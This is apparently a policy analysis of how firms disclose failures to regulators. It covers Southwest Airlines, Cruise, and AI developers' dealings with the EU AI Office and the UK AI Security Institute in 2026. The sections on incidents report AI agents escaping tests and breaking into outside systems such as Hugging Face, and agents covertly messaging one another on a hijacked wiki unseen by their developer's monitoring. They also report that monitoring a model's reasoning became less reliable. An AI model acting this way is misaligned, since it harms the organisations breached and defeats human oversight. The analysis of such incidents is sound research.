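On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA had required these inspections after a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight and one person died. Southwest told its FAA maintenance inspector the next day. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector should have made sure the airline grounded the aircraft. Instead, he encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure, which the FAA accepted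 on 19 March.

In that disclosure, Southwest stated that it now complied, which meant that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. But after first notifying the FAA, it flew them on 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Some of the aircraft passed several times through airports where the airline could have inspected them. When it finally inspected the affected aircraft, it found cracks in five.

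Southwest's first report was prompt, and the prospect of immunity may have encouraged it. The FAA hadn't reviewed the airline's system for following such safety orders since 1999, so an airline that stayed silent could reasonably have expected to escape detection. Personal ties may also have made reporting easier. The manager who handled Southwest's voluntary disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the official who now received them.

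Southwest's false statement is harder to explain as fear of the FAA inspector, because the inspector knew that the aircraft were still flying. The Office of Inspector General told Congress that he had "permitted—and encouraged" the formal disclosure. Southwest may have wanted to avoid the cost of grounding 46 aircraft, to protect its immunity, or both. The inspector general's review doesn't establish which, but either motive would mean that leniency alone was not enough to make the airline candid.

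The programme also made it easy for violations to continue. An inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without anyone else reviewing it. The FAA repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures without ensuring the airline had solved the underlying problem. From December 2006, Southwest violated four safety orders eight times, including five times in 2008. The inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the repairs.

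One of the whistleblowers fared worse within the FAA than the inspector who had let the aircraft fly. After the whistleblower voiced his concerns, someone complained about him anonymously, and the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months. It never substantiated the complaint. The inspector moved to another FAA office, and by April 2007 the agency's own reviews had found him complicit. The FAA didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November. It later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

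The Southwest case shows that an airline can report a violation quickly under a promise of immunity and then mislead the regulator about the repair, but not how many other airlines did the same. The inspector general warned that the FAA couldn't be sure the problems were unique to Southwest, because the same weaknesses existed throughout the programme. The FAA could have estimated how common such problems were by checking a random sample of other airlines' disclosures against their maintenance records.

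### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

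Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. More than 100 employees knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators on 3 October 2023, including some who took part in the meetings. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the dragging and "let the video speak for itself". In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. The staff didn't mention the dragging, supposedly because they had expected officials to ask about it.

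The internal messages are mostly about the press. Early news reports blamed Cruise for the first collision, and executives wanted to show that the human driver had caused it. One government affairs executive wrote that the company was "under siege" and had no chance against the headlines. Cruise was trying to expand its service at the time, so bad publicity threatened its business. Even after Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, they kept showing journalists a video that ended before the car hit the pedestrian.

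At 1:12 a.m. the same executive asked for a video to show policymakers, ending when the pedestrian landed in front of the car. This request is less incriminating than it looks, because Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that executives knew about the dragging before an engineer posted the news at 3:45 a.m. The evidence also suggests that nobody showed this version to regulators.

Cruise employees said they had fully discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, none of which could suspend the company's driverless permit. They didn't raise it with the DMV, which could. We would expect this if they feared enforcement. However, the video played properly in the meetings with the city agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, also received the full video within hours of its meeting.

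Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had sought to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) presented this as a finding that Cruise had *not* intentionally misled regulators, which is a stronger claim. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM, didn't interview any regulators and couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Incompetence is less damaging to admit than deceit, and Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) reports that GM hoped admitting to poor leadership would help return its cars to the road.

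When the investigation came out in January 2024, Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the omissions and had offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

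This admission is the most direct evidence in the case that enforcement affected what Cruise disclosed. An internet problem might explain why officials didn't see a video, but it can't explain a false written report. However, a company may accept prosecutors' wording to end a case, and the admission doesn't show whether the employees involved most feared a fine, a suspension or more bad publicity. It also doesn't show how Cruise usually reported accidents. This was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, so there were no similar accidents to compare it with.

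If Cruise had calculated its interests carefully, it would probably have told the DMV everything. The police, the fire department and NHTSA all had access to the full video on the day of the meetings, so the DMV was almost certain to find out within a few weeks even if Cruise kept quiet. Cruise's silence therefore fits poorly with a model in which firms correctly estimate their chance of detection. Its executives may have underestimated that chance or been too preoccupied with the next day's news to consider it.

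## What AI developers have told the EU AI Office and other evaluators

Most of the regulators in the earlier cases had been able to punish firms for years. The European Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026, so we can compare what developers told it before and after it could fine them. Any difference would be hard to attribute to the threat of fines, because the change affected every developer at once. It also came within weeks of several incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Officials would have asked about those incidents even without the new power.

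### A year of duties without fines

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one, assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents without undue delay. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 1848's copy of a Commission press release, lists cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among its examples of systemic risks.

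The Commission could not fine a provider that neglected these duties for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office instead received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It planned to continue these talks after August 2026 and use its new powers where talking wasn't enough.

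Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains what the Office can now do:

- It can demand documents and answers through a request for information.
- If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of scientific experts raises an alert, it can evaluate a model itself. The provider then has to give it access, which can include the source code.
- It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

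The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The €15 million figure applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so small developers risk a larger share of their turnover than large ones. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15 percent of turnover.

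Sources disagree on the maximum fine for ignoring a request. Christoph gives 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, while an article on the legal news site Mondaq gives the full 3 percent. The Mondaq article lists Christoph's lower figures as the maximum for a different offence, giving wrong information to a national authority, which applies to providers of AI systems (finished products rather than models). Christoph has probably confused the two rules.

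The Act also lets providers settle. If a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it will take no further action. This is a form of leniency, but unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, which rewards firms for disclosing violations, it rewards a promise to reduce a risk.

If the earlier Digital Services Act is any guide, fines are unlikely to follow quickly. That law began to apply to large online platforms in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

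Providers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more requests to companies that don't sign. American plants gained much the same advantage by disclosing violations to the EPA, which then inspected them less.

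### Documents

The earliest complaint about reticence dates from 24 March 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an unnamed official said larger providers had hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger providers had hesitated even over the summary of training content, which the law already required.

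The official named no company and gave no figures, and officials who want more cooperation have a reason to complain that they aren't getting it. But the summaries are public, so outsiders can check whether they exist, and later events partly support the remark. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that by August many developers had provided only sketchy information about their training data or none at all. The Commission then sent formal requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions.

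Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only a handful of companies develop the largest models, so most of the 30 were probably small or medium-sized. Some small providers may have been forthcoming in March, but small providers as a group were not clearly more open than large ones. OpenAI, one of the largest, said it was publishing training-data summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

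All of this reticence developed before the Office could fine anyone. Fear of enforcement could still have contributed, because providers knew when fines could begin and could expect the Office to keep whatever it had received by then.

The copyright questions were one of two sets of formal requests the Commission sent in August. In the other, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the requests did not cover every provider because the Commission had already been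 in close contact with some of them for months.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates these requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak both reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them. The 29th was also a Saturday. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen one of the letters.

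It is also not entirely clear whether companies had to reply. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, although the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. But the August requests concerned *models*, which fall under a different article of the Act. Euractiv reports that model providers are legally obliged to supply information the Commission formally requests, but that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them for not replying.

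The companies therefore had to reply, though ignoring the first letter would probably not have led directly to a fine. Lying was riskier, because model providers can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and each request must state this. So a company with something to hide had more reason to delay than to send a false answer.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from the report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Constantin notes that her outlet had not verified this.

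Luca Bertuzzi reported both the Euronews story and the official's remark in March, so the claims that large developers hesitated and that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied too little depend on the same journalist's reporting. "Insufficient" could mean that the companies left out damaging information, or that they sent honest documents that didn't answer the Office's questions.

Other parts of the October report have better support. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, though again she did not name the recipients. Five days earlier, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. These may have been the August requests and not a new round, because the subjects were the same and Virkkunen later mentioned no other requests between August and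 November. "Investigating" is also too strong if it implies a formal procedure, because in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as something the Commission could do next.

On 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that every company had answered the August request and that the Office was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. That looks much better than the previous year, when more than 30 companies had not published a mandatory summary or had not answered an informal question. But Virkkunen was describing the safety questions to the leading developers, so her statement may not cover the companies that the Commission had asked about copyright. A company can also reply without being candid. The replies do suggest that the power to fine did not stop the leading developers from answering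 questions, and it may have made them answer more reliably.

### Access to models

An authority that can test a model relies less on what its developer chooses to disclose. In August, testers at the UK AI Security Institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Institute cannot punish developers, so its access to models is a natural comparison for the access the AI Office has.

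| Time in 2026 | Model | Authority | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | UK AI Security Institute | Tested | Named minister and published results |
| May | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | EU AI Office | Discussed, not given | The Office's director |
| May | A new OpenAI model | European Commission | Offered | OpenAI's negotiator |
| June | Anthropic's Mythos | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offered | Unnamed people |
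| By September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Tested before release | UK government spokesperson |
| September | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | Not given before release | Press report, not officially confirmed |
| September | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | ENISA | Testing began | Press report |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it thought the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

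European authorities had little opportunity to test Anthropic's model Mythos. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos worked from those talks, but it had not been able to run its own tests.

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it.

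Anthropic let a body that could never fine it test the model, while the AI Office, which would soon be able to fine it, had to wait. This appears to support the industry complaint, but the AI Office also had no power to demand the model at the time. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, a step that would have created binding duties. Under Commission guidelines, internal use can also count as a market release, but only if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

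The two authorities also differed in their capacity to run tests, which The Decoder considers the main reason for their unequal access. The UK Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

OpenAI faced the same law and the same August deadline as Anthropic, but its conduct in May is harder to reconcile with a general fear of the AI Office. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. However, Osborne said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves, and a company can offer a model for that purpose without inviting a regulator to look for violations. The offer also doesn't establish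 that any testing took place.

Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA before any other EU body. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited anonymous sources when it reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let the agency join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe also mentioned the offer that month. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act against model providers, though it supports the Commission department responsible for technology. If Anthropic mainly wanted to keep its model away from the authority that could fine it, ENISA was a safer choice than the AI Office, though the two are not completely separate.

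ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. Anthropic may not have been responsible for the whole delay, because the US government temporarily restricted exports of the model in June, which cut off foreign users. On 1 September, before ENISA could test Mythos 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have the newer version.

The *Financial Times* reported that the UK Institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release either, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web repeated the report without verifying it, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. A UK government spokesperson did not address the claim directly, but said the Institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

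The *Financial Times* called this the first time that a developer had kept a major model from the Institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's figures from April, when the Institute had tested at least 16 models but only three frontier models before their public launch. The newspaper may have meant a narrower group of models, or the other tests may have involved models that were already public when the Institute was founded. Either way, the Institute received early access less routinely than the word "first" suggests.

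If the report about Mythos 5.1 is accurate, Anthropic withheld a model from the Institute, which had no power to punish it, so the absence of a threatened fine was not enough to secure access in this case. The Institute has no legal right to the next model either, while the AI Office has been able to demand access since August.

### Reports of incidents

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay but doesn't specify a number of days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories of the Code of Practice agree to report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days.

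In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Euractiv had reported this by 26 August, so the notification came no more than 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. OpenAI may have met the Code's five-day deadline or missed it by up to about a month. The notification may have come in July, when the Office could not yet fine OpenAI, or in August, when it could.

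OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack. The duty applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. Constantin reports that some lawyers also argue that the Act exempts research and testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend to such incidents. If the Act did not apply, OpenAI voluntarily notified an authority that could already fine it or would soon be able to.

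This is still weak evidence of candour, because OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The second incident began in the spring, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. They used it for two months to message one another and left about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI publicly confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they spoke publicly about it.

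Regnier later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but he would not say when. It is therefore unclear whether the company told the Commission as soon as its leaders learned of the incident and stayed silent only in public, or waited until the researchers' findings were in the news, as a firm that cooperates only once caught would. Regnier added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Next Web took this as a sign that the Commission was examining the report's substance.

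The Code's five-day and 15-day deadlines don't clearly apply to the wiki either, because the agents stole nothing and caused no demonstrated harm. OpenAI said the industry needed common standards for reporting such events, and promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks.

Developers other than OpenAI also had incidents to report. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September the company published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Borak also mentions an incident involving a Meta model.

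These companies described their own failures in public, which most firms earlier in the history of industrial safety did not do. But their public statements can't show what they told regulators, because a company chooses the timing and wording of a blog post, whereas in a report to the AI Office it has to answer the Office's questions.

The incidents also led the European Commission to convene its scientific panel of outside experts for a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

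A month later, the Portuguese journalists asked Virkkunen whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the Act requires. She said they had, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but added that the reports had not given the Commission a complete picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Both statements could be true if the companies reported only some incidents, or reported some only after journalists had written about them.

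Virkkunen also attributed the gaps to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents are doing. Outside researchers found the agents on the wiki and OpenAI's monitoring did not, which supports her explanation. A missing report may therefore reflect poor monitoring rather than concealment. The Commission would need to know when a company first learned of each incident to tell the two apart.

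On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

With the first of these questions, the Commission sought the total number of incidents, which it needs to calculate a reporting rate, but it asked the same companies whose reports it wants to check. It has a few independent sources. Hacked organisations and outside researchers exposed the best-known cases, and Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission could collect incidents from these sources and check whether and when each developer had reported them, much as OSHA's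 inspectors rebuilt factories' injury logs. This sample would overrepresent incidents that outsiders can see, so it would probably make developers look more candid than they are.

The replies to the November questions may prompt the Commission to take further action. In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

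## Why AI developers held back: the explanations compared

The AI Office got less information than it wanted in several areas. Large developers hesitated over summaries of their training data, Anthropic did not let the Office test Mythos, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. Developers may have feared enforcement, but they may also have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright lawsuits. They may have been following a political strategy or responding to pressure from Washington. They may also have doubted that the Office could handle dangerous models, or that the AI Act covers models before release. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different behaviour.

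| Explanation | Who should hear most | What developers should withhold | What should change after 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement exposure | Bodies that can't punish | Failures and possible violations | Developers volunteer less and answer demands narrowly |
| Trade secrets and copyright lawsuits | Anyone who keeps information confidential | Training data and methods, even when the news is good | Little, apart from what the law compels |
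| Political strategy and US pressure | US bodies, then governments Washington trusts | Whatever Washington considers sensitive, or is useful in bargaining | Little, because the important decisions happen elsewhere |
| Security and capacity | Bodies with skilled staff and secure systems | Dangerous models, but not ordinary paperwork | Little until the Office has more staff and better systems |
| Doubt about the law's scope | Any authority, about released models | Tests of unreleased models and incidents involving them | Little until the Commission or a court settles the question |

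The prediction for enforcement exposure is less certain than the others. Admitting a failure and hiding one both became riskier when the Commission gained its powers, so even developers who feared enforcement might report more.

### Fear of enforcement

The AI Act gives developers little reason to report their own failures because, unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, it offers no fixed penalty reduction for doing so. In the simple model of self-reporting, a firm never gains by coming forward if it gets no reduction or other benefit, unless it faces a penalty for concealment.

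A penalty for concealment might lead developers to report only minor failures. Suppose the Commission can fine a developer 100 for concealing a failure, on top of the fine for the failure itself, and has a 25 percent chance of discovering a hidden failure. If the fine for the failure is 20, the developer reports it, because reporting costs 20 and hiding it costs 30 on average. If that fine is 80, the developer hides the failure, because reporting costs 80 and hiding it costs 45 on average.

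Anthropic's conduct in the spring also fits this explanation. It let the UK Institute test Mythos Preview and offered the model to ENISA before the AI Office, and neither the UK Institute nor ENISA could fine it. The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic that the AI Office reportedly found insufficient fit as well, because companies might hand over such documents to appear cooperative without supplying evidence against themselves.

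Developers may fear a corrective order more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt more than a one-time penalty. If a model's EU sales provide a fifth of a developer's turnover, withdrawing it there for six months would cost 10 percent of annual turnover, more than three times the maximum fine.

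However, developers may doubt that the Commission will use these powers. An unnamed EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on US technology. If American developers agree, they have less reason to fear enforcement than the text of the Act suggests.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct at the end of July is hard to explain by fear of the AI Office. Two days before the Office could fine anyone, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these briefings as voluntary, so a company that wanted to avoid the Office could have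 let officials find out when the public did.

But the briefings revealed little that the companies could have kept hidden. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its systems, and Anthropic was about to publish its own account. The approaching August deadline may even have encouraged the companies to speak first. The briefings therefore show that both companies were willing to talk to the regulator, but not that they would have reported a failure that nobody else was going to discover.

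A disclosure in September is better evidence against the enforcement explanation. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public document that describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It published this unflattering result when the AI Office could already punish the company. The disclosure may have contributed to the Commission's November questions about monitoring, the kind of consequence industry complains about, but the prospect of such questions didn't stop OpenAI from publishing.

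### Training data and copyright

The summaries of training data are public, so officials, authors and publishers can all read them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders find out whether developers may have used their work and, where appropriate, exercise their rights. Creative industry bodies were already raising concerns about how the EU was applying the Act to general-purpose models when the duties began in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*.

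A developer that publishes an honest summary may therefore help someone sue it, and the cost could be larger than any fine. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit over pirated books. Even if the AI Office promised never to fine anyone over a summary, developers would still have a reason to keep their summaries vague.

Developers have complained openly about these parts of the rules. When Google signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the Code's copyright provisions an overreach.

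The safety chapter covers the most demanding duties, including reporting serious incidents. A company that mainly feared safety enforcement should have been most reluctant to sign that chapter, but xAI accepted it and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. This suggests xAI was more worried about disclosing its data, or about the cost of the copyright rules, than about disclosing its failures. Rejecting those chapters had limited legal effect, because the Act's own duties on copyright and training data apply whether or not a company signs the Code.

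Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection could reflect real doubt about the law, a campaign for lighter rules, or fear that regulators would use Meta's commitments against it. Public statements like his have the same weakness as the surveys of environmental managers, because companies prefer to give respectable reasons and a developer is unlikely to admit that it expects to be fined for honest answers.

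Trade secrecy is a better explanation for the developers' silence about data than for any silence about incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published accounts of their models breaking into other organisations' systems, so they didn't treat those incidents as trade secrets, though they may have withheld technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

### Permission from Washington

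During the spring negotiations over Mythos, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Quartz (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Washington had already cited national security in blocking some of Anthropic's attempts to let more organisations use Mythos. If these reports are right, the AI Office's failure to get access in May might be only weak evidence of what Anthropic thought of the AI Office.

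A company could use the need for permission as an excuse, but the US government soon showed it was willing to intervene. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. The controls covered everyone outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

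Anthropic had offered ENISA access less than two weeks earlier. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) says that ENISA received the model at the start of June. But the Commission, which was in a better position to know, said on 1 July that the invitation had not yet led to effective access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

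The export controls directly explain only part of ENISA's wait. Washington lifted them on 30 June, after 18 days, but ENISA didn't begin testing until September. Some of the remaining delay may also have come from Washington, since Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government before it extended Mythos to international partners. But in early June the EU and Anthropic also still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. As a cybersecurity agency, ENISA might reasonably take time to consider that question.

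During the ban, some private companies that had tested the model early, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older preview version while ENISA lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). This does not fit the explanation that Anthropic was hiding from a regulator that could fine it, because ENISA was not that regulator.

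US politics may also explain why Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to US organisations in September but not to the UK Institute. The *Financial Times* reported that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to The Next Web. If so, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

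This is speculation about motive, and no report says that Washington told Anthropic to exclude the UK. At about the same time, OpenAI let the Institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so there was apparently no general ban on sharing new models with Britain. Anthropic had more reason than most to be careful. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) explains that the company had resisted some military uses of its models, that the Pentagon had labelled it a procurement-security risk, and that it had sued the government, alleging retaliation. OpenAI was under pressure too. According to Chatham House, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

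There is less evidence that developers held back as a bargaining tactic of their own. They might have hoped that waiting would bring weaker rules. As enforcement began, the EU was trimming parts of the AI Act, and President Trump firmly opposed regulating the sector. But the EU's main delay was for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and it kept the August date for general-purpose models.

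### Could the AI Office handle the models?

A developer whose model can break into computers has good reason to ask who will use it, on which machines and for what. The UK Institute could answer better than the AI Office. In August 2025 the Institute had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

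The AI Office also found it harder to recruit. It could hire only EU citizens, it offered salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, and its hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. At least two of its staff moved to the UK Institute in 2025.

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the Office's powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks. The Commission then announced 38 more staff, and Mätzler reports that the Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In October, AFP still put the total at about 125, as Transformer had a year earlier, so these counts may not all cover the same staff.

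The Commission had also promised a blueprint for structured access, which suggests that it lacked an agreed procedure for testing a developer's model. None of this proves that the Office had insecure facilities, or that Anthropic kept Mythos from it for that reason. But a developer would probably have preferred the UK Institute's experienced team to the Office's new one even if neither could punish it.

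Capacity explains the other episodes less well. An understaffed office can still read a summary of training data, so a shortage of testers doesn't excuse a developer for not publishing one. According to Mint, the EU gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. If a European body was ready for that model, it is less clear why none was ready for Mythos, though OpenAI's model may have been less dangerous. In September the UK Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, though comparable US organisations did. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the Institute had more overall capacity than its US counterpart.

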